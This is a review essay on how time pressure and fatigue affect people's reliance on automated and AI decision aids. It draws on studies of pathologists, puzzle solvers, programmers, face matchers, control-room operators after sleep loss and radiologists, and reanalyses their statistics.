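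Giving the AI's estimate more weight under the time limit may even have been sensible. When two estimates are about equally good and their errors are independent, averaging them is better than using either alone. If one gets worse, it should count for less. Suppose the AI was as accurate as an unhurried pathologist. (It came closer to the truth than the unaided estimate in 297 cases and was further from it in 234.) The best weight for the AI's estimate would then be 0.50 without the limit. With the limit, the pathologist's error rises from 13.55 to 15.29 points, and the best weight for the AI's estimate rises to about 0.56. Rosbach and colleagues observed the same rise of 0.06. The match is partly luck, since the accuracy figures are imprecise, but it shows that a change of this size need not be a bias.

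It is harder to tell whether the extra reliance was overreliance. When the AI was closer to the truth than the pathologist's unaided estimate, its figure had a weight of 0.74 in the aided estimate, compared with 0.30 when it was further away. So the pathologists seem to have followed good advice more than bad, though they still gave bad advice some weight. Part of this difference would appear without any AI, because a pathologist who was far off the first time will probably be closer the second time. The published comparison does not separate hurried from unhurried estimates, so it can't show whether the time limit made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

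### Anchoring, confidence and experience

The researchers also describe the result as anchoring, the tendency for people's judgements to move towards a number they have seen. They modelled the aided estimate as a weighted combination of the pathologist's unaided estimate and the AI's figure. Without the time limit, the weights were 0.57 for the pathologist's estimate and 0.41 for the AI's. With it, they were 0.50 and 0.48. This analysis describes the same shift in the same data as the reliance scores, so it adds little to the evidence from those scores.

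Higher reliance on the AI under time pressure also largely explains a result that at first seems to point the other way. In their study of agreement, Rosbach and colleagues found that the more the AI's figure differed from pathologists' unaided estimates, the further they stayed from it, and that this link was weaker under time pressure. They concluded that the time limit reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. But the link will also weaken if pathologists move further towards the AI whatever its figure.

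Ordinary inconsistency can look like reliance on the AI in both the reliance score and the weights, and this affects the time result. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will give different answers even if nobody advises them. The reliance score ignores the direction of a change. If a pathologist says 30% alone, sees an AI figure of 50% and then says 20%, the estimate has moved away from the AI, yet the score is 10 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.25. Hurried estimates probably scatter more, and more scatter tends to raise the score even among people who ignore the AI. The model of weights accounts for direction, but a hurried first estimate is a poorer guide to the second, so its weight would fall anyway and some of it would shift to the AI's figure. Scatter could also account for some of the 38 negative consultations, since a pathologist who says 27% one week might say 23% two weeks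 later. A group that did the second round without the AI would have shown how much of the movement is ordinary inconsistency.

The explanation for the extra reliance is also uncertain. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure feel less sure of themselves and rely on the system to save effort. But average confidence in aided estimates barely differed, at 3.65 out of 5 without the time limit and 3.63 with it. In their model of reliance, greater confidence in an aided estimate was also associated with more reliance on the AI, not less.

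Participants were in four categories of experience, and reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up, so the gap between the least and most experienced was about three times the effect of the time limit. Experience cannot explain the difference between hurried and unhurried estimates, because every participant made both. But more than half of the participants were in the top category, so it is unclear whether a deadline would affect junior pathologists more.

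### How realistic the time limit was

To set the time limit, the researchers first estimated that a person needs about seven seconds to think, move the mouse and type an answer. People in a pilot test found this too short, so the team raised the limit to ten seconds, the average time that the fastest pilot participant took per image. Most people would therefore have taken longer without a limit. A shrinking bar at the top of the screen changed colour as time ran out, and after three-quarters of the time the image blurred, as did the AI's panel in some conditions. Participants could still answer after the deadline, with no penalty other than the blurred view.

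With the AI, a participant had about seven and a half seconds to study the tissue, read the AI's percentage and look at the example cells. That left little time to switch on the dots and check which cells the program had misread. The time limit may therefore have reduced checking as well as the time for forming an opinion, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Routine work is slower, though close comparisons are hard to find. In *Ki67 assessment in invasive luminal breast cancer*, pathologists judged by eye the share of cells that stain for a marker of cell growth. They took an average of 1.2 minutes for a whole slide and two minutes for its most active region. Those areas are much larger than the images in Rosbach's experiment, but the figures suggest that ten seconds is an extreme condition. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists at work are short of time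 because many specimens are waiting, not because each one is timed. They can hurry through easy samples and save time for a difficult one, which a fixed limit for every image prevents.

The order of the rounds is a bigger problem for the AI result than for the time result. Everyone worked without the AI first, so some of the improvement in the second round may come from practice or from remembering the images. *National digital pathology projects in Switzerland* describes a study of 69 participants that has the same weakness. The time limit applied to half of the images in both rounds, and random assignment determined whether people worked with it first or second. Some participants may have kept up their hurried pace after the limit was lifted, which would make the measured effect of the time limit too small.

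The number of images limits the findings as much as the number of people. Each participant saw only 20, and the AI's estimate can have been on the wrong side of the 25% threshold for only some of them. If a handful of images produced all 38 negative consultations, the results on wrong advice depend heavily on what those images looked like. The participants' data are public, so others could take the images on which the AI was badly wrong and compare the pathologists' errors with and without its advice, and with and without the time limit. That would test whether time pressure worsens automation bias, although with so few images it could detect only a large effect.

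## Deadlines in puzzles, visual search and programming

The pathologists in Rosbach's study gave the AI's figure slightly more weight when they had only ten seconds, and this did not seem to make their estimates worse. Researchers have found the same shift towards the aid in other tasks, and sometimes a larger one. Whether the shift helps or harms depends mostly on how accurate the aid is compared with a person in a hurry.

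### Searching drone images

Stephen Rice and his colleagues studied deadlines in a series of papers that includes *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008). In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had participants look for targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more than those who had time to evaluate its recommendations. The extra dependence improved the overall result when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure made the result worse when the aid was unreliable.

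*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises a related experiment that Rice and Keller published in 2009. People with enough time tended to ignore the recommendations of a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to follow the recommendations and did as well as the aid or better.

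Some arithmetic shows when following the aid is the better choice. Suppose the task is to decide whether an image contains a target. The aid is right with probability *a*, the person is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, one of them must be right, and the chance that it is the aid is

a(1 − p) ÷ [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

This is more than one half when *a* is greater than *p*. The table applies the formula to an invented person who is right 85% of the time without a deadline and 70% of the time with one.

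| Accuracy of the aid | Chance that the aid is right in a disagreement, no deadline | Same chance, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 89% |
| 80% | 41% | 63% |
| 60% | 21% | 39% |

This person should follow the 95% aid in every disagreement, deadline or not. A deadline improves the result only by stopping people from overruling an aid they should have followed anyway, which fits what Rice and Keller saw. The person should overrule the 60% aid even in a hurry, so depending on it more lowers accuracy. The deadline changes the better choice only with the 80% aid.

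The formula treats all of a person's answers as equally reliable, but people are surer of some images than others. A person can do better than the aid by following it except when a target is unmistakable, and some hurried participants probably did this.

Tunstall and Rice varied how hard the target was to spot and found that time pressure brought less benefit when the target was easy. One reason, based on the formula, is that a hurried person still spots an easy target, so *p* stays high and there is less to gain from the aid.

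People may also keep following the aid after a deadline is removed. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students did two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. They had to hurry in both sessions, neither, only the first, or only the second. Students who had hurried in the first session did just as well in the second whether or not they had to hurry again, because they kept complying with the aid even when they had time to overrule it. This habit worked well with such an accurate aid, but with a poor one, people would keep making the mistakes of hurried work even when they had more time.

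### Logic puzzles with a timer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of presenting AI advice, each with and without a time limit. Participants recruited online played a doctor who treats aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules, such as that migraine, thirst and bloating together call for tranquillisers, and the participant had to choose one medicine. Two medicines were correct for each alien. The one that treated more of the symptoms scored 1, the other scored 0.5, and a wrong medicine scored 0.

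The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the weaker correct one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. One group saw its recommendation, with a short reason, along with the puzzle. Another group answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third group got a random mix of these two kinds of help and no help, and a fourth never got any help.

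Two on-screen clocks showed the time limit. One counted down the session, and the other suggested 60 seconds for each alien, plus 20 to reconsider after late advice. The text turned orange and then red as time ran out, but participants could still answer. Without clocks, people in the main experiment took 76 to 86 seconds per puzzle, longer than the suggested time. The best performer in each group won three dollars, which also put everyone under a little pressure.

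In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute shifts, with the clocks on in every other shift. Swaroop and colleagues expected people who saw the advice first to overrely more with the clocks on, meaning they would more often give the AI's answer when it was wrong or second best. Overreliance rose only from 51% to 56%, which could be chance (p = 0.13). But people who had worked with the clocks on kept up their pace in later shifts without them, much as Rice's students had kept following their aid, so the shifts without clocks were a poor comparison.

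The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people a single session of 20 minutes, either with clocks or without.

| | Score, no clocks | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance | Score, clocks | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
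| Mixture | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

For people who saw the advice with the puzzle, the clocks raised overreliance from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008), but their scores barely fell and they worked almost twice as fast. Overreliance was possible only on the 40% of puzzles where the AI did not give the best answer, so the 18-point increase amounts to about seven more overreliant answers per hundred puzzles. Some of those answers still earned half a point, and people who would have made a mistake on their own lost little by copying the AI's.

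The clocks cut the average score by 15 points for people working without the AI and by three points for people who saw its advice with the puzzle. The gain from the AI therefore grew from 11 points to 23. Rosbach's averages showed the same pattern, but the evidence is not strong here either. Only about 20 people worked without the AI in each condition, and the published standard errors imply a standard error of about seven points for the 12-point increase.

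The table doesn't show how often the unaided group's answers matched the AI's poor recommendations. People working alone under time pressure may also settle for the weaker medicine, because it satisfies the rules and looking for a better one takes time. Some of their answers would then match the poor recommendations without any influence from the AI. Swaroop and colleagues could have counted these matches by assigning a recommendation to each puzzle in the unaided group and not displaying it. They did not, so part of the rise from 41% to 59% may be due to haste.

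Checking would not always have prevented these errors. If the AI suggests the second-best medicine, a participant who checks it against the rules finds that it works, and would have to search through the other medicines to find a better one.

The hurried group that saw the advice with the puzzle did best if the aim is to treat many aliens well in a limited time. At its average pace and score, it would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes, compared with 17 for the group that answered before seeing it and 14 for the group without AI. This ranking would change in a job where a wrong treatment does more harm than a delayed one.

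Swaroop and colleagues also split the people who had AI help into two equal groups by how much they overrelied on it. A person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with or without the clocks. Those who overrelied less scored higher than the AI alone and higher than people working without AI, while the others did not reliably beat the AI. Part of this gap follows from the definition of overreliance, because agreeing with poor recommendations lowers the score. But the result largely held when the researchers grouped people by the first half of the session and compared their scores in the second half, so overreliance seems to be a fairly stable difference between people.

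People who overrely more may need different help from those who overrely less. Among hurried people in the mixture condition, those who overrelied more scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice at once and 70% when they had to answer first. Those who overrelied less did about as well either way and were faster when they saw the advice at once. These are exploratory comparisons of small groups. Personality questionnaires gave only weak evidence about who would overrely.

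Participants in this experiment were new to the task, and the AI was a script. Later studies with other people and other aids have mostly found a shift in the same direction. The time limit affected Rosbach's pathologists, most of whom had long experience, much less than time pressure seems to have affected Swaroop's puzzle solvers, though the two studies measured reliance differently. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found that people judging whether two photographs showed the same person gained most from an automated verdict when they had the least time to look.

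### Time to look and time to decide

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer first and then reconsider after seeing an AI's suggestion. They separately varied how long people could study the problem at the start and how long they had to make the final decision.

People followed the AI's suggestion more when they had longer for the final decision, the opposite of what would be expected if time pressure simply made people rely on the aid more. The effect of a shorter first look on reliance varied by task.

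The difference probably depends on when the advice appears, because a short deadline favours the answer that takes the least further work. In Cao's experiment, the person already has an answer when the suggestion appears. Changing it means reading the suggestion, comparing it with one's own reasoning and deciding that it is better. People who run out of time before finishing that work stay with what they had, and Cao and colleagues did find that participants generally kept their first answers. When the advice appears along with the problem, as it did for Rosbach's pathologists, accepting it is the quickest way to have an answer at all.

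This explanation predicts that time pressure in Swaroop's study raised overreliance more among people who saw the advice at once than among those who answered first. Overreliance rose by 18 points in the first group and, rather than falling, by eight points in the second. The larger increase in the first group fits the prediction, but the difference between the increases has a standard error of about nine points. Swaroop and colleagues point out that overreliance may depend on how hurried people were in each phase, but their design could not separate the effects of hurry in different phases.

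The extra reliance in Cao's experiment may also include a good deal of sensible correction, since people with more time can check a suggestion, see that it is right and accept it. Rastogi and colleagues, whom Swaroop and colleagues cite, found instead that people with more time moved further from the AI's prediction and closer to what they knew themselves. More time allows more thinking, and its effect on reliance depends on whether people start from their own answer or the AI's.

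### Programmers with one hour or four

The tasks so far took seconds or minutes and had a single answer. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had experienced freelance programmers build a small web application, such as a recipe finder or a timer for work breaks, with any AI tools they liked. The researchers randomly assigned 20 programmers to a one-hour deadline and 20 to a four-hour deadline.

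A program that takes an hour to write contains no single piece of advice to accept or reject, so the researchers needed another measure of reliance. They recorded each participant's screen, mouse and keyboard, and a language model turned the recordings into a list of steps. For every step that involved an AI tool, another model wrote out the steps that an average person would have taken to reach the same point without it. If *n* is the number of steps the participant took and *m* the number in the version without AI, the offloading score is

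(m − n) ÷ m

Suppose a programmer takes 100 steps, ten of them with AI, and each of those ten would have taken six steps by hand. Without AI, the work would have taken 90 + 60 = 150 steps, so the score is 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. The score estimates the share of the work that AI saved the programmer.

The average score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four (p = 0.018). The published test implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.26 for the difference, so the true difference could be very small or almost twice the observed one.

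The deadline seems to have changed what people asked of the AI more than how often they used it. Both groups took about the same number of steps with AI, 17 with one hour and 18 with four, but the one-hour group did fewer by hand. Going by the averages, an AI step replaced roughly eight manual steps in the one-hour group and five in the four-hour group. The one-hour group also reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of exchanges, compared with 11.9% for the four-hour group, which more often left the output unused (22.8% against 15.6%). In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) found something close to the reverse in a simulation of military strike planning. Their participants used the automation more often under time pressure but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

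Padmakumar and colleagues ran the experiment to test the score. They assumed from earlier work, including that of Rice, Swaroop and Rosbach, that time pressure increases reliance, so they argued that a valid score should be higher in the one-hour group. If the two groups had scored the same, the researchers would have had reason to blame the score, so the experiment is a weaker test of the effect of deadlines than its p-value suggests. The groups did not clearly differ on the other measures. The share of the final code that came from AI was 15.2% with one hour and 5.2% with four (p = 0.072). The two groups rated the mental demand of the task almost equally, so it is also unclear how hurried the one-hour group felt. People with four hours took only about 17% more steps, so many of them probably did not need the extra time.

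The score does not count errors, and nobody recorded when the AI was wrong, so a high score may reflect a programmer who sensibly handed over routine work. The researchers also asked each participant ten questions to test how well they understood their own finished program. Higher scores went with slightly worse understanding (a correlation of −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers excluded the roughly 30% of participants who had used AI heavily and still understood their programs, but excluding people who do not fit a pattern will always strengthen it. In interviews, some heavy users with poor understanding said they had asked for a typical version of a feature and never checked what the tool had built.

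### Less checking or a worse answer

A deadline can increase reliance on an aid by reducing verification or by making people's own unaided answers worse. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017), people matched faces without any aid, and their accuracy fell when the time target was reduced to about four seconds. By the formula above, people should side with an aid more often when their own answers get worse, so only the increase in reliance that comes from less verification counts as automation bias.

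Most of the experiments above mix the two effects. When they hurried, Rice's participants, the programmers, and the puzzle solvers in Swaroop's study who saw the advice at once all had less time both to work things out and to check.

Hua and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of a worse first answer. Their 129 participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the photographs disappeared, participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system that was right on 92.3% of pairs, and gave a final answer. They could not check the system's answer against the photographs, so the display time could affect only how well they had seen the faces. The system improved accuracy at all three display times, and most when people had seen the faces only briefly.

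This shows that a deadline can make an aid more useful without reducing verification. It does not show that hurried people were more willing to change their minds, because people who make more mistakes on their own disagree with the system more often. If they switch in the same share of disagreements, the system will correct more of their mistakes. Accuracy fell on pairs with wrong verdicts at all three display times, but the evidence is limited because each participant saw only two such pairs at each display time. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces gave no significant results, probably because people were already good at the task without help.

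*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* measured checking directly. Participants searched for letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid, while the researchers tracked how much of the image they searched with the mouse. Time pressure made people worse at telling images with a target from images without one, but only when they had no aid. People searched less under time pressure and with the aid, so the deadline did reduce verification, but aided accuracy held up because the aid was good. People with the aid still always did worse than the aid alone, whereas Rice and Keller's hurried participants had matched their aid.

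Cao's experiment also separates the two effects, by independently varying the time allowed for the first look and for the final decision. Shortening the first look should mainly harm a person's own answer, while shortening the final decision should mainly limit checking. The results were mixed for the first look and went against the usual expectation for the final decision, so neither effect reliably makes people rely more on the aid.

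Hua and colleagues mention targets of 40 to 70 seconds for each passenger at passport control, while people with no time limit take five or six seconds to compare two faces. An officer under such a target may have enough time for the comparison, unless documents, questions and the queue use it up. If they do, more time to look at the face before the system's verdict appears would help the officer's own judgement, while extra time afterwards would help only if the officer used it to look again.

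## Fault diagnosis after a night without sleep

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) found that participants in a simulated control room checked an automated aid more thoroughly after more than 20 hours awake than they did during the day. Only one of the 16 people who encountered the aid's single mistake at night followed it, compared with seven of the 16 who encountered it by day. If people skip checks to save effort, as Skitka suggested, those who had been awake all night should have skipped more of them.

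### The simulated life-support system

The 32 participants were engineering students, each paid €150. They supervised a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system, which normally keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits by itself. When a part such as a valve broke, an alarm came on, and the student had to find the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair took a minute, during which the student controlled the faulty subsystem by hand. A wrong repair order left the fault in place.

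Alongside the main task, students had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and confirm the connection with the cabin by clicking on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

The aid displayed a diagnosis with each alarm. Half of the students then planned and carried out the repair themselves, while for the other half the aid carried out the whole repair once they had confirmed the diagnosis. To check a diagnosis, students could click to see tank levels, flow rates and history graphs, each of which appeared for ten seconds. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), two to four of these readings were enough to confirm most diagnoses. A check therefore took a few clicks, which is more effort than glancing at a gauge in Skitka's simulation but much less than looking up a drug in Lyell's.

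The students first had four hours of practice and passed a 45-minute test. Each then worked two sessions a week apart, one from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and one from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m. They had to get up at 8 a.m. on both days, and the researchers checked this with a motion sensor. Half did the day session first.

A session had five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Students worked without the aid in the first and last blocks and with it in the middle three. The aid diagnosed 36 faults in a row correctly, 18 in each session, then misdiagnosed one extra fault at the end of the second session's fourth block. Reichenbach and her colleagues had told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and explicitly warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

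### Checking by day and at night

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness rating, from 1 (wide awake) to 7 (almost asleep) | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Mean reaction time in a simple test | 293 ms | 309 ms |
| Share of the needed readings opened before the first repair order | 92% | 97% |
| Time from the alarm to the first repair order | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

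The ratings and reaction times confirm that the students were tired at night. The share of readings they opened is better evidence of extra care than how long they took, because tired people do most things more slowly.

A gap of five percentage points is small, roughly one extra reading every 40 minutes with six faults per block and about three readings per fault. But the daytime average combines two groups that checked differently. The seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis by day had opened 75.5% of the needed readings across the aided blocks, and they checked less as the session went on. The nine who caught the mistake had opened 94.9% and stayed careful. On the wrong diagnosis itself, the nine opened every reading they needed and the seven opened 61.5%. At night, the whole group kept checking at a high rate.

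The seven students who erred still opened more than half of the readings. Some may have missed or discounted the one that contradicted the aid, as Skitka proposed. Others may have looked at it without taking it in, a possibility that Manzey and colleagues describe. The same paper reports that in two earlier studies with a simulated life-support system, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. The daytime rate of 44% is within that range, but the night-time rate of 6% is unusually low.

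The blocks without the aid help to show whether sleep loss changed the effect of the aid or only the students' general accuracy. Working alone, students chose the right repair first for 91.9% of faults in the first block and 96.1% in the last, an error rate of about 4% to 8%, with no difference between day and night. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, the error rate was 44% by day but 6% at night, about the same as without the aid. This comparison is rough, because nobody diagnosed the critical fault without the aid, and it may have been harder than the others. Still, it suggests that sleep loss weakened automation bias.

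### The costs of the extra care

During the day, students responded to the connection icon faster with the aid (1,907 ms) than without it (2,006 ms). At night, their responses became slower as the session went on, even while the aid was running. They also rated the workload higher at night, especially the effort, and the oxygen level was outside its limits for longer.

The aid that carried out repairs gave tired students the most support. With it, they identified faults as quickly at night as by day, but when they returned to manual work in the last block, they were considerably slower at night. Students whose aid gave only a diagnosis were slower at night in the first block with the aid and then caught up. They had no more trouble returning to manual work at night than by day. An employer might therefore want more automation for routine faults on night shifts, but the staff will cope less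 well if it breaks down.

### Hockey's compensatory control model

Reichenbach and her colleagues interpreted these losses with a model that the psychologist G. R. J. Hockey published in 1997. According to *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel*, the model has two levels of control. In familiar work under little stress, people keep up their performance automatically and with little effort. When the demands exceed what this routine control can handle, they notice the strain and can put in more effort to protect the main task. Effort is limited, so performance declines elsewhere, as people react more slowly to minor tasks or use shortcuts that take less thought. Hockey called these declines latent decrements because they don't show up in measures of the main task.

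*Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* describes a later version, in which people accept the discomfort of extra effort if they consider the goal important enough. Otherwise they lower the goal or give it up.

Several of Reichenbach's results fit the model. Tired students correctly identified as many faults as rested ones, but they reported more effort and were slower with the connection icon. However, their recording of carbon dioxide levels, also a minor task, did not get worse at night.

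The model predicts that tired people will keep checking the aid if checking is part of the main task, but will drop it to save effort if it is an optional precaution. Reichenbach and her colleagues wrote that it was difficult to derive clear predictions from the model. Earlier evidence suggested that people would drop it. Hockey, Sauer and their colleagues had found that people supervising a system after a sleepless night kept up their fault diagnosis but took in less information.

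Protecting the main task, even if that includes checking, should only keep checking at its daytime level, but Reichenbach's students checked more than that. She and her colleagues suggest two reasons, which the experiment did not test. Tired students may have been more afraid of making a mistake, since other researchers had found that people take fewer risks after up to 36 hours without sleep. Or opening the readings may have helped them to stay awake. The second reason would apply mainly to quiet work, in which people have spare time and struggle against sleepiness.

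Findings from Harrison's (2000) review of research on sleep loss may also explain the result. Harrison found that people can still do complex tasks that follow rules after a short period without sleep, apparently because they find the tasks interesting and make more effort. Despite the effort, they make worse decisions when they have to deal with the unexpected, a change of plan or competing distractions. A wrong diagnosis after 36 correct ones was unexpected, but students could catch it without improvising, by opening the readings they had been taught to check and comparing them with the diagnosis. Sleep loss might do more damage where people have to work out for themselves how to check an aid.

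### How much one night can show

Reichenbach's main result depends on 32 decisions, because each student faced one wrong diagnosis. The published test gives p < 0.02, but it treats yes-or-no outcomes as measurements on a scale. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small counts, gives about 0.04. If one student in each group had decided differently, so that six erred by day and two at night, the p-value would be 0.22. The error rates differed by 37.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 61 points.

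The claim that the type of aid made no difference is even weaker, because it rests on comparing groups of eight. If two of the seven daytime errors had occurred with one aid and five with the other, the difference could still easily have been due to chance (p = 0.31).

The order of the sessions is another problem. The aid's mistake always came in the second session, so everyone who met it by day had already used the aid at night, and vice versa. Students who checked the aid thoroughly at night and found it right every time may have returned a week later convinced that checking was unnecessary. Their experience with the aid would then explain part of their daytime errors. The comparison of how much students checked does not have this weakness, because all 32 worked in both conditions and half started with each.

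The students also had good reasons to be careful. They knew they were in an experiment, earned a fair sum for it and had been explicitly warned to check. The rested students had heard the same warning, so it can't explain the difference between the groups, but it may have shown the tired students where to direct their extra effort. Employees without such a warning might direct it elsewhere. One sleepless night is also unusual for most people. A nurse or control room operator on a fourth consecutive night shift has slept badly for days and may no longer treat tiredness as a reason to be especially careful.

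### Working at five in the morning

Participants in Reichenbach's night session had been awake for a long time and were tested during the hours when the body is least alert. *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, a NASA-funded study by Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, separated these two factors. It used the same simulator and aid, but participants came in at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. and did not have to stay up.

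The 49 people who did this task completed four blocks. The aid was right in the first two, gave a wrong diagnosis in the third and was unavailable in the fourth. People working at 5 a.m. opened the oxygen and nitrogen readings more often than those working at 5 p.m., particularly before the wrong diagnosis. They also took more steps to check the wrong diagnosis than they had taken to check a correct one, while the 5 p.m. group did not. This difference between the groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.08).

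The extra checking did not lead to better decisions. On average, 89% of people's repair orders were correct when the aid was right, 17% when it was wrong and 66% when they had no aid. Time of day did not change this pattern. Clegg and colleagues write that the more active monitoring helped the early-morning group with its diagnosis, but this is true only of the number of steps.

Training may explain why checking helped Reichenbach's students more. They had four hours of practice and a test, while Clegg's participants had 30 to 40 minutes of instruction and a short practice block. Opening the right reading helps only if the person knows what it should show. Clegg and colleagues acknowledge that the early start was also a milder strain than a sleepless night. They cite an analysis of earlier studies in which night hours tripled the harm done by sleep loss.

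In another session, 47 people did four cockpit tasks by hand at 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. Most scores were the same at both times. The exception was detection of a red warning light, which was 85% in the afternoon and 64% in the early morning, a difference that appeared only when the tracking task was difficult. People generally rate watching the lights as the least important of the four tasks, so this is the kind of loss Hockey's model predicts. They had no aid, so the result concerns attention in general.

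### Two hours with drones and an hour in a self-driving car

People also tire from doing the same thing for a long time. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours. An aid proposed an answer for each image the drones sent back. Students counted green diamonds on a map in one task, and decided whether the aid had marked the right tanks for attack in a harder one. The aid was right 86.7% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

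The students became much less engaged over the two hours. On the tank task, the accuracy of those with the poorer aid held steady for about 45 minutes, fell for the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, probably because they knew the end was near. Students agreed with the aid less and less on the tank task, even when it was the better aid, although Wohleber and his colleagues had predicted that tired people would rely on it more to save effort. Agreement on the diamonds showed no clear trend.

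A falling rate of agreement can be good or bad. Someone who always gives the right answer will agree 60% of the time with an aid that is right 60% of the time. At the start, students agreed with the aid more often than it was right, and by the end less often. Wohleber and his colleagues suggest that people see evaluating the aid as an extra task and stop doing it when they tire. Tired students may also have answered carelessly, which would lower agreement because a random choice between two options matches the aid only half the time. Or they may have learned how often the aid was wrong. Everyone had the aid throughout, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it reduced or worsened the decline in accuracy.

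The supervisor of a self-driving car may have almost nothing to do. Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, had 59 people do two simulated drives of about 48 minutes each, one steering by hand and one watching the car drive with their hands on the wheel. They had slept their usual six hours or so a night over the previous two weeks. In all three parts of the study, they felt sleepier after watching than after steering, and while watching they made more of the slow rolling eye movements that mark the transition to sleep. In one part, they averaged 14.5 of these movements when watching and 5.0 when steering. They also had more lapses in a reaction test after watching, except in the part where they had listened to music.

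The researchers use a slowing of 15 ms in this test as a benchmark because it matches the average effect of a blood alcohol level of 0.5 grams per litre. Reichenbach's sleepless students had slowed by 16 ms, and they still caught the aid's mistake. The difference between the students and the drivers may lie in what they had to do. In the simulated capsule, an alarm went off every few minutes, and the students had readings to open and repairs to order. The drivers could put extra effort only into watching the road.

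Flynn-Evans and colleagues compared people with and without automation, but the car never failed and nobody had to take over, so they measured sleepiness rather than omission errors. They cite an experiment by Saxby and colleagues in which drivers who had only been monitoring braked and steered later in an emergency than those who had been driving, and were more likely to crash into a van. In automated driving, the automation itself causes some of the tiredness, so a researcher who compares tired and rested drivers has to make the tired group tired before the drive starts.

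### Radiologists late in the day

Most of the evidence about fatigue in real work comes from radiologists. Michael Bernstein and his colleagues at Brown University analysed 97,671 screening mammograms read by 18 radiologists in 2018 and 2019. The Hospitalist reported that radiologists with less than five years of experience recalled more women for further tests as the day went on. Their odds of recalling a woman rose by about 12% per hour for tomosynthesis, a scan that produces hundreds of images per patient, and by 9% for ordinary digital mammograms. With a 12% hourly rise, a radiologist who started by recalling 9% of women would be recalling about 13% after four hours. More experienced radiologists showed no significant change.

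Most of the added recalls were false alarms. Bernstein and his colleagues suggest that less experienced radiologists compensated for their fatigue by recalling a broader range of women. That resembles the caution of Reichenbach's students, but the data can't prove this explanation. Nobody randomly assigned mammograms to times of day, and the researchers didn't know how long each radiologist had been at work. They also did not compare reading with and without a computer aid, and their article doesn't mention one.

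*Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reviews other studies of radiologists, none described as using an aid. In one, 12 radiologists read bone X-rays less accurately after an overnight shift than during the day (0.806 against 0.926 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In another, residents working more than ten hours at a stretch made major errors in 2% of their reports during the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* reported a similar rise in CT reading errors, from 1.1% in the first half of the day shift to 3.7% in the second half of the night shift.

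Shorter spells of reading did not have this effect in a trial with mammograms from more than a million women in England. Two people read each batch of about 35. In half of the pairs, both readers went through the batch in the same order, and in the other half, one of them went backwards. If readers had become less alert towards the end of a batch, pairs reading in opposite orders would have found more cancers, because the two readers would have been least alert for different women. Both kinds of pair found the same number of cancers.

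Night work does not always produce more errors either. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital where colleagues corrected emergency reports slightly less often at night than by day, although the difference could be due to chance. Radiologists there read about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, and the hospital limits shifts to 12 hours and requires a day of rest before a night shift. The lighter caseload at night could therefore have offset some of the effect of tiredness.

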